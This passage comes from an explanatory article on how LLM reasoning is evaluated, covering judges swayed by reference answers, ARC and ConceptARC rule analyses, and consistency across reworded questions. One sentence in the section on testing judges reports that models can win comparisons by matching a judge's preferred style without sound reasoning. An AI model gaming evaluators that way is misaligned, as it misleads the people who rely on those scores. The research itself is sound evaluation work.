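Even an accurate judge may apply the wrong standard. In another example, a model had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It first gave the factor as 4, expressed doubt, used prime factors to correct it to 12, confirmed this by another method and answered 23. The judge gave the trace 2 on every dimension. That mark is fair if the trace is judged as a finished solution, but noticing and fixing mistakes is also part of good reasoning. A rubric designed for polished solutions will tend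 to penalize models that show their corrections.

### A judge that knows the answer

The judge in the Filtered Reasoning Score sees the reference answer, so it could mark a trace down for a wrong conclusion without having found a bad step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how much seeing the reference answer affects judging. They collected 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions and, with physicists and AI systems, labelled the first false step in each. Eight models then judged the solutions with and without the reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the judges, had also written a third of the solutions.

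Performance is given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Seeing the reference answer raised it from 0.64 to 0.80, but the improvement in catching errors was confined to solutions with wrong final answers:

| Type of solution | Number | Effect of seeing the answer on the share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | +30 points |
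| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | 24 | −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3) |

A program that checked only final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on these solutions. But it would miss all 24 solutions with correct answers and flawed reasoning, which are the ones a step score is meant to find.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the judges a false reference answer. When this answer matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had located the first error exactly without a reference, it passed the solution after seeing the false one. When the false reference contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new objections blamed a correct step in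 the middle of the argument.

False reference answers misled stronger judges too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best judge without a reference answer, but the share of flawed solutions it flagged fell from 83% to 19% when the false reference agreed with the solutions. Relying on a reference answer is sensible if it is right, but 16 of the 99 that Yeadon and colleagues had examined closely were wrong or physically unsound.

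The finding about flawed reasoning with correct answers rests on only 24 solutions. Eight of their errors were in side explorations or were repaired later, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. The swapped answers are stronger evidence because the reasoning stayed the same. They don't show how much the Filtered Reasoning Score would change if its judge couldn't see the answer, but that would be easy to test.

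### Hiding the conclusion

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each reasoning trace and asked an evaluator which option the remaining reasoning supported. A trace counted as inconsistent if the evaluator picked a different option from the model or couldn't decide. They tested about 65,000 responses by six models to multiple-choice questions in six languages, translating the responses into English first.

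Qwen3-32B was about equally accurate in Hindi (78.5%) and Korean (78.4%), but its inconsistency rate was 4.4% in Hindi and 9.8% in Korean. The inconsistency rate therefore shows a difference between the two languages that accuracy does not. Inconsistency was also higher among wrong answers, at 18.8% for the same model in Korean.

The evaluator, Llama 4 Scout, is a weak point because it agreed with people on which option a trace supported in only 15 of 24 test cases. Its error rate on that test was far higher than most of the rates it was meant to measure. Translation errors could also make traces in any language but English look inconsistent.

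People who rated the traces in this study saw the question, so those who knew the subject could fill gaps in the reasoning from their own knowledge. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the judge sees only the trace and the letters of the options, so it has to report the trace's conclusion. Neither design tests whether the steps are true, so a clear argument from a false premise to the model's answer passes both.

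### When a score correlates with nothing

The coherence rating in the Filtered Reasoning Score nearly duplicates two other ratings, but a different measure with the same name shows the opposite pattern. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) uses 975 questions from four benchmarks to score seven models on six dimensions: correctness, agreement between repeated answers, robustness to rewording, efficiency, similarity between repeated traces, and coherence.

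For coherence, a small classifier checks whether each sentence contradicts the next. The score is 1 minus the average share of contradictory pairs. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the score had no significant correlation with correctness (−0.083, p = 0.68) or any other dimension. Şenol and colleagues conclude that coherence adds information that correctness lacks.

A score can be unrelated to correctness without measuring coherence, as a random number would be. Showing that this score measures coherence would require comparing it with people's judgements of the same traces, which the study doesn't do. The study cites earlier work in which scores from classifiers of this kind correlated with human judgements at no more than 0.45.

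This measure in particular is questionable. A one-sentence response automatically gets a coherence of 1 because it has no pair of sentences to compare, so a model can get a perfect score without giving any reasoning. The incorrect step "12 × 30 = 350" doesn't contradict the next step, "350 − 45 = 305", while a correction such as "The factor is 4. No, it is 12" does contain a contradiction. Phi-2, the least accurate model, had the highest coherence. All seven models also scored higher on yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge than on arithmetic problems, which may reflect how the classifier processes equations.

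In the same study, consistency first looked like a separate dimension from correctness because it was measured poorly. The study's first version counted repeated answers as consistent only if their full texts were identical, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" counted as a disagreement. When Şenol and colleagues compared the extracted answers instead, consistency correlated with correctness at 0.93. They say the evidence for separate dimensions now comes mainly from coherence.

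### Testing the judges

Judge models themselves need to be tested on solutions in which people have already found the errors. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a judge model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem or mark every step as correct. The test covers only the first error because a later step can follow properly from a false one, which makes its correctness debatable. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school to olympiad level.

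The usual score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions (a) with accuracy on correct ones (b) as 2ab/(a + b). A judge that is right on 60% of flawed solutions and 90% of correct ones scores 72%. A judge that approves every solution scores zero, even if most of them are correct.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises the original results, in which process reward models often did worse than prompted general models on problems harder than those in their training data. Later training methods have improved process reward models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one trained without step labels that beats a prompted judge built on the same base model. Step labels still seem to help, since the best overall result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) came from a model trained with large-scale step supervision.

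The human labels are uncertain too. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement on the step to 64%. A judge that names a neighbouring step may therefore be as good as the person who wrote the label.

Strong models with long traces pose a further problem. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) used a process reward model to score solutions to competition problems, counting only those with correct final answers. They also had GPT-5 measure the share of a reference solution's steps missing from each response.

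| Model, without tools | Accuracy (%) | Step score | Reference steps missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 | 93.0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 88.6 | 48.1 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 73.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 38.8 |

GPT-5 ranks last on the step score, although it solved the most problems and omitted the fewest reference steps. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite other work suggesting that such scorers confuse fluency with correctness and handle long, self-correcting traces badly. Part of the gap may come from which solutions were scored, because GPT-5 solved more problems and its set probably includes harder ones. GPT-5 also judged its own work when it counted missing steps, and a valid solution that takes a different route can omit many reference steps.

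A step scorer can also miss what a solution leaves out. When the models could run Python code, their average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but they more often replaced a derivation with a numerical search. Each step of such a solution may be correct even though nothing proves the result. Similarly, a process reward model that scored all traces ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first on the mathematics benchmarks despite its repetitions, because each repeated step was valid on its own.

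*TRACE* (2026) cites evidence that models can win comparisons by matching a judge's preferred style, even without robust reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that if developers train a model on one judge's scores, testing it with a judge from the same family is circular. It recommends using a different judge, human ratings or a result that a program can check.

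Newer tests focus on long traces, where one bad step can affect dozens of later ones. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that single judges can handle short answers but fail on long traces, so it uses a panel of models instead. A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, but all seven judges in the answer-swapping experiment erred in the same direction.

Test data for long traces is also hard to collect because some types of natural error are more common than others. *ReasoningLens* (2026) has GPT-5.4 insert errors of chosen types into traces already screened for mistakes. This gives every type enough examples, but an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than one a model makes on its own. Yeadon and colleagues used only natural errors for that reason, and found just 24 flawed solutions with correct answers among 237.

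## Grid puzzles: the right output from an unintended rule

A reasoning trace with dozens of claims is hard to grade. It is easier to have a model state the rule behind its answer in a sentence or two and grade only that statement. Researchers have tried this with grid puzzles, where finding the rule is most of the problem.

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by removing the smallest shape. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. The tasks are meant to require only basic notions of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so Chollet proposed ARC as a fair comparison of general reasoning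 in people and machines. In 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on 100 ARC tasks. People have averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

One correct answer to a counting task doesn't show that the solver can count in other settings. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore uses simpler tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, which makes 480 puzzles. People solved about 91% of them, with three tries at each.

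### Performance and competence

A test score (performance) can differ from the ability behind it (competence). A student's score can overstate their ability if they memorised the answer key, or understate it if they misread the questions. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

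Each model attempted all 480 puzzles and returned both a grid and the rule in words. The models received the puzzles either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for the colour of each cell, or as images. The human answers are first attempts from the 2023 study, whose participants worked with images. The table gives the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
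|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Measured by accuracy alone, o3 does slightly better than people on text puzzles and fails almost completely on image puzzles unless it can run Python code. Some of Claude's answers are marked wrong only because of their format. If the marking rule also accepted grids with commas or extra brackets, Claude's score on text puzzles without Python would rise from 60.2% to 72.5%.

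The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. They labeled a rule "correct-intended" if it fitted the demonstrations and used the concept the designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it fitted them through some other pattern, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them.

### A rule based on colour codes

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

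Gemini's rule can fit a demonstration by accident. Suppose, for example, that all the shapes are the same size, and blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4.

| Shapes from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: blue, yellow, green, red | blue and red | blue and red |
| Test: green, blue, yellow, red | green and red | blue and red |

The digits are arbitrary labels, so recolouring the shapes would change which ones Gemini's rule removes.

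An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the task is to find the middle colour of a strip. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. For a strip coded 2, 5, 7, this gives 5, the middle colour. But it would also give 5 for a strip coded 5, 2, 7, where the middle colour is 2. Claude's answer to the test grid was correct, so it received full credit for accuracy.

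Other unintended rules replaced a concept with a feature that happened to correlate with it. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude picked the one whose colour filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule would have worked on all of the task's test grids, so even three correct answers wouldn't have exposed it. Another task had only two plausible outputs, so a rule that ignored the deciding feature would be right about half the time.

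### Why accuracy overstated ability with text

These are the percentages of each type of rule among correct grids. The models worked with text at medium effort.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, without Python | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| o3, with Python | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Python | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
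| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

When o3 had access to Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overstate how well models grasp the intended concepts.

This comparison leaves out the puzzles that a model failed, even though it may have stated the intended rule for some of them. Combining the published shares gives the percentage of all 480 puzzles for which a model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The figures below are for models with Python.

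| Model and format | Correct grid (%) | Intended rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With text input, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude and o3 found it about equally often, although o3 was 20 points more accurate, because Claude often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Checking the stated rules therefore helps separate failures to find a rule from failures to apply it, which accuracy alone can't do.

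The digits may be part of the problem with text. In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" and gave ARC tasks to a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They infer that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. A tokenizer may also split rows of punctuation less neatly than rows of digits, which would make the grids harder to read regardless of the model's training.

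### Why accuracy understated ability with images

When given the puzzles as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for about 30% of the puzzles. The models often got the grid size wrong, put a shape slightly out of place or confused colours. Such visual errors affected 49% of o3's classifiable answers with Python, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

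Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, found the same weakness on three similar sets of visual puzzles. They had a model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions couldn't reveal a pattern across images. Models solved the puzzles much better with these descriptions added than from the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions, a weaker one came close to the strong model's own score. In a manual check of the models' reasoning, about 80% of failures began with a misperceived image.

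The 80% figure probably overstates the role of perception, because the researchers attributed each failure to the earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid and would also have inferred the wrong rule, they counted only the misreading. The line between seeing and reasoning is also unclear in these puzzles. The researchers prompted the describing model to look for features that people notice, such as objects and their shapes, but deciding which cells form an object can be part of the puzzle. Still, marking only the final grid gives no way to separate perception from reasoning.

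### How reliable the rule labels are

A stated rule is useful evidence only if it is connected to the answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was correct. With Python, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and format, excluding unclear rules and invalid grids. This makes it unlikely that the models stated one rule and followed another that gave different results. However, a model could still have found the grid some other way and then described it.

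The labels also required judgement. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed the classification, and the team discussed any disagreements. In a separate test, four annotators independently labelled 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reliable enough to compare models with people, where the differences are large, but not to interpret differences of a few points.

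The labels describe a model's overall mix of rules more reliably than its rule for any one puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the overall share of each type of rule was stable, but a model's rule for a given puzzle got the same label all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

The human comparison is weaker because the 2023 study asked people for a rule only after they had solved a puzzle, so nobody knows how often those who failed had the right idea. Almost 19% of the rules for solved puzzles were also missing or too unclear to classify. If those people had reasoned like the rest, about 91% of correct human answers would have come from the intended rule. If none of them had found it, the figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's 72.7%. The true figure is probably nearer 91%, since a vague description doesn't imply a bad rule, but the size of the human advantage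 depends on how these unclassified answers are counted.

The vocabulary of the rules is consistent with the labels. People more often used words such as "shape" and "square", while the models more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "value". However, the people worked from pictures and the models from rows of digits, which could explain much of the difference.

### Is the human rule the right standard?

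Gemini's sorting rule explained every demonstration, so "remove the top and bottom shapes" isn't the only logically valid rule. Digits have an order, and it isn't absurd for a solver that receives digits to use it. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the intended ones, not wrong, and acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. The designers of ConceptARC relied on their own intuitions about human concepts.

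The case for the human standard is that unintended rules tend to fail on new grids. The same published shares give the percentage of correct grids for each type of rule, again with text and Python:

| Rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96 | 95 | 77 |
| Unintended | 55 | 54 | 36 |
| Incorrect | 35 | 16 | 24 |

The intended and unintended rules all fitted the demonstrations, but the intended ones led to the correct test grid far more often. This comparison is partly circular, because the correct grid comes from the intended rule. If two rules explain the demonstrations equally well, marking one wrong on the test grid only shows that it isn't the designers' rule.

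Rival rules rarely seem to mislead people. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC tasks. They started from a program for the intended rule and had a language model propose changes to a few of its lines. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid the person had drawn. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers. Of those, 20.9% matched a rule that fitted some of the demonstrations, and only 1.7% matched one that fitted them all.

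Most human errors therefore don't seem to come from rules that are as good as the intended one. But the search stays close to the intended program, so it could miss a very different rule. It also covers only wrong answers, so it can't find an unintended rule that gave the right grid. The study also found that models, like people, often adopt rules that are too simple or fit only part of the evidence.

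The human standard is appropriate for judging whether ARC scores show humanlike abstraction. It is less appropriate for measuring reasoning in general, where an unintended rule matters mainly if it fails in situations the solver should be able to handle.

### Replacing the human annotators

Classifying thousands of rules by hand is slow. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a workshop study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, uses a judge model instead. One model attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each, and the judge scored its understanding of the concept from the reasoning trace alone. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, a correct answer had flawed reasoning or a wrong answer had sound reasoning.

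The 38% combines cases where accuracy overstates understanding with cases where accuracy understates it, so it doesn't show which error is more common. It also includes the judge's own mistakes. The human labels for o3, Gemini and Claude imply mismatches of 19% to 24% with text and Python. The two studies defined understanding differently, so the higher figure isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs to be checked against human labels.

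Another approach is to make the model use its rule in several ways that a program can check. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave models the demonstrations from 400 ARC tasks and set five tests for each:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work back from an output grid to a possible input.

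Five leading models produced the correct grid for 63% to 89% of tasks but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Some drop is inevitable when a model must pass five tests instead of one, so the change in ranking is more informative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 24 percentage points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 on the ordinary test but passed all five tests about as often (38.6% versus 37.6%).

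*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer on that test agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed by definition, since a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. The programs also check answers against the designers' rule, so *PotARCin* still relies on a human standard even though it doesn't use human annotators.

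### Ten test grids for each rule

More test grids give an unintended rule more chances to fail. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that builds tasks from three parts: a layout of shapes, a way of selecting some of them, and an action such as recolouring or moving. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test grids. Reviewers found faults in 6.2% of the tasks. The researchers corrected these faults, and in a second review, 99.75% of the tasks were judged valid.

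The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93.2% of tasks but all ten on only 23.2%. On 70% of tasks, it solved some grids and failed others that follow the same rule.

These partial successes could come from an unintended rule that works on some grids, or from the right rule applied badly. The model also answered each test grid in a separate response, so it may have inferred a different rule each time. Occasional mistakes in applying the right rule are unlikely to explain all of the partial successes, because a model that knew every rule and made mistakes on 5% of grids would still solve all ten grids on about 60% of tasks.

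A further experiment suggests that three demonstrations often leave a rule uncertain. A small model that learned only from the demonstrations solved all ten grids on 2% of tasks when given three demonstrations per task, and on 58.3% when given 24. This model works very differently from a language model, so the extra demonstrations might help Qwen less.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new tasks to be no harder and suspect that the old ones were in recent models' training data, because they have been public since 2023. But the two sets also differ in design. In the new counting tasks, the answer appears as coloured stripes laid over the original grid, which may be harder to produce than the separate bars of the old tasks. Qwen's score on counting fell from 91% on the old set to 33% on the new one.

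### Evidence from inside the model

The rule a model states may not reflect how it processed the puzzle, so Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this list at the end of the third demonstration, when the model has all the information it needs to infer the rule, and tested whether similar tasks had similar lists.

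For a given label, such as the action "recolour", they took one task, a second task with the same label and a third with a different one. The score is the share of such comparisons in which the two tasks with the same label are closer together. Chance gives 50%. In layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, where grouping by action was strongest, the scores were:

| Tasks that share | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Action (such as recolouring or moving) | 73.4 |
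| Concept (such as "inside and outside") | 64.5 |
| Layout of shapes | 62.5 |
| Way of selecting shapes | 57.7 |

Tasks with the same action might look alike, so the researchers also compared only tasks with similar grids. The score for actions fell only to 71.6%, while a score calculated from visible features of the grids, without the model, was about 60%. So the model's representations contain information beyond these features about what happens to the shapes, and they reflect the action more than the concepts used to organise the benchmark.

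Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They didn't alter the representations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this information when it solves a puzzle. Grouping by action also can't distinguish an intended rule from an unintended one that performs the same action. Gemini's sorting rule correctly removed two shapes, but it selected them by colour code instead of position. How a rule selects shapes is the feature that Qwen's representations reflected least.

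## Repeated and reworded questions: how stable a correct answer is

ConceptARC-100 tests each rule on ten grids, because a model can solve one grid with a rule that fails on the next. The same approach works on other benchmarks and doesn't require reading the model's explanations. Researchers still mark each answer right or wrong, but they collect many marks by repeating a question or changing details that don't affect how to solve it.

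### Right every time

Pass@k requires at least one correct answer in k attempts, while all-k success requires every attempt to be correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its attempts are independent, its all-k success is p^k. Its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, since all k attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of a correct answer (p) | At least 1 of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right | All 100 right |
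|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 94% | 6% | 0.002% | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 99.99% | 66% | 19% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 96% | 85% | 37% |
| 0.999 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

A model that reads invoices with 99% accuracy therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake.

Pass@4 and all-4 success can rank models in opposite orders. Two models in the first section both averaged 42%. Model 2 had the higher pass@4, but its all-4 success was zero, compared with 33% for Model 1.

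The formula p^k applies to a single question. On a benchmark, all-k success also depends on how the errors are spread across questions. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly has an all-4 success of 66%. A model that always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest has the same accuracy, but its all-4 success is 90%. All-k success well above p^k, where p is average accuracy, is a sign that errors are concentrated on certain questions.

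### New numbers, same method

GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known benchmark that varies its questions, turns GSM8K problems into templates. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one about a cook who peels and then sautés some food. If she peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, then 90 shrimps take 15 minutes to peel and 30 to sauté, or 45 in all. A program can change the name, the food and the numbers. If she instead peels 12 clams a minute and sautés 40 in 15 minutes, then 120 clams take 10 + 45 = 55 minutes. A model that solves the first version by reasoning should also solve the second.

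A small drop in accuracy on such variants is weak evidence of memorisation. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 questions, so it could easily score 93% on the originals and 90% on the variants by chance. Averaging over many sets of variants makes the variant score more precise but not the original score. New numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, which lowered accuracy in GSM-Ranges.

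GSM8K has also become too easy to separate strong models, some of which score above 97%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UGMathBench*, therefore used 5,062 undergraduate problems from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The system already varied the numbers to stop students from copying one another. Each problem in the benchmark has three versions, and the results give three figures:

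- **Average accuracy** is the mean accuracy over the three versions.
- **Effective accuracy** is the share of problems that the model solves in every version.
- **The reasoning gap** is average accuracy minus effective accuracy.

OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest effective accuracy of 23 models, solving 56.3% of the problems in all three versions. Its average accuracy was about 12 points higher, at about 68%, so most of its correct answers were stable across versions. If it had an independent 68% chance of solving each version, it would have solved only 31% of the problems in all three.

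A gap of zero does not by itself show true, robust reasoning, although Xu and colleagues treat it as the mark of it. A model that solves nothing has a gap of zero, and so does one that has memorised all three versions of half the problems and fails the rest. The gap also depends heavily on accuracy. If a model solves each version independently with probability p, the gap is p − p³, which is 4 points for p = 0.98, 38 points for p = 0.6 and 10 points for p = 0.1. Xu and colleagues also divide the gap by effective accuracy, which gives ratios from 21% to 197%, but this ratio tends to rise as accuracy falls. Effective accuracy is easier to interpret than the gap or the ratio.

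Random word choice can't explain much of the gap, because the models always chose their most likely next token. Arithmetic mistakes may explain a good deal of it. Calculation errors were a major problem for o1-mini, which sometimes made different kinds of errors on different versions of the same problem.

### Searching for the versions that fail

Random variants can miss the ones that a model finds hardest. Mondorf and colleagues search for those instead, keeping the logic of each template fixed. They judge how hard a variant is for a model by how unusual the model's response looks beside its correct responses to other variants of the template. They measure this in two ways:

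- **Edit distance.** They count the token edits between the new response and the most similar correct one, relative to length.
- **Distance inside the model.** At a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, they average the lists of numbers that represent the response's tokens. They then compare this average with those for 200 correct responses, allowing for how much the correct ones vary. If each response had a single number x, the score would be ((x − μ)/σ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the correct responses. A response three standard deviations away would score 9.

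Both scores are fairly good at detecting wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response had a higher internal distance than a correct one 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 78% for edit distance, which is much simpler to calculate, and only 44% for perplexity, a common measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model.

The search changes one detail of a problem at a time, keeps the variants with the highest scores and continues from those. It produced drops in accuracy up to five times as large as random variants did. These are worst-case drops, and a user who meets ordinary variants will see smaller ones. Each model also gets the questions hardest for it, so the drops aren't a fair comparison between models.

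Mondorf and colleagues also suggest that the distance ranks failures by severity. In the examples they inspected, low-distance responses were mostly right, medium-distance ones typically had small arithmetic errors, and high-distance ones often went badly wrong. That would make the distance a graded score for the whole solution. However, the evidence is a few worked examples, and an unusual response may use a different valid method. The seven models tested, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, are also much weaker than the best current models.

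### A passage that changes nothing

Another way to alter a problem is to add information that looks relevant but isn't. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer, and a second version of each that includes such a red herring. The problems have a median length of 226 words, and the red herrings add a median of 37 without changing the answer or the method. Thirty-eight models attempted each version ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without, which gave about 45,000 scored responses.

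The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, which is well within chance. Models that reason at length before answering lost about as much accuracy as those that can't. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't detectably reduce the loss caused by the red herring.

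On average, the models also rated the problems with a red herring as easier than the originals. A user who relied on a model's difficulty ratings to decide which answers to check would therefore check the wrong ones.

These are the results for responses where the prompt asked for an explanation:

| Measure (%) | Original | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 57.9 | 45.9 |
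| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Stability over five attempts | 87.8 | 86.9 |

Stability is (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the answer changes over the five attempts, so one change gives 80%. Stability barely changed although accuracy fell by 13 points, so repeating each question and checking only for disagreement would have missed the drop. The average also doesn't show that models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models changed their answers between attempts.

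The drop in the second row suggests that the red herring changed the method and not just the final calculation. But the judge model that marked the reasoning also had the correct answer and the worked solution, and the physics experiment with swapped reference answers showed how strongly such information can sway a judge. A second judge agreed with 97.6% of a sample of the marks, though two judges can share a bias. The design also can't separate the effect of the misleading content from the effect of the extra length. That would require a third version with a neutral 37-word passage.

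### Sixteen correct answers

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that both repeats and rewords its questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

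Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the variations as changes to the wording, objects or layout that keep the logic the same. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each, which makes 16 correct answers. The models worked without web search or code.

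OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and passing 92.4% of families. The top five models passed an average of 85.8% of families, and the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6%. When passing a family required only one success in four attempts instead of four, the top five all scored 100%.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so its errors were mostly concentrated in a few families rather than spread across all of them. At 97.8% accuracy, the model made an average of 0.35 errors per family of 16 answers. Only 7.6% of families contained any errors, so those families averaged between four and five each, compared with just over one if the errors had been independent.

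Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The exam therefore consists of easy questions that earlier models had got wrong, and models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than their scores suggest. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2 points, so models with similar scores may be equally reliable.

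According to Faisal, human raters also made mistakes on these questions. They averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%, even though the exam kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. The human average can't be compared with the 92.4% figure, which covers sixteen attempts.

### Noise or bad reasoning?

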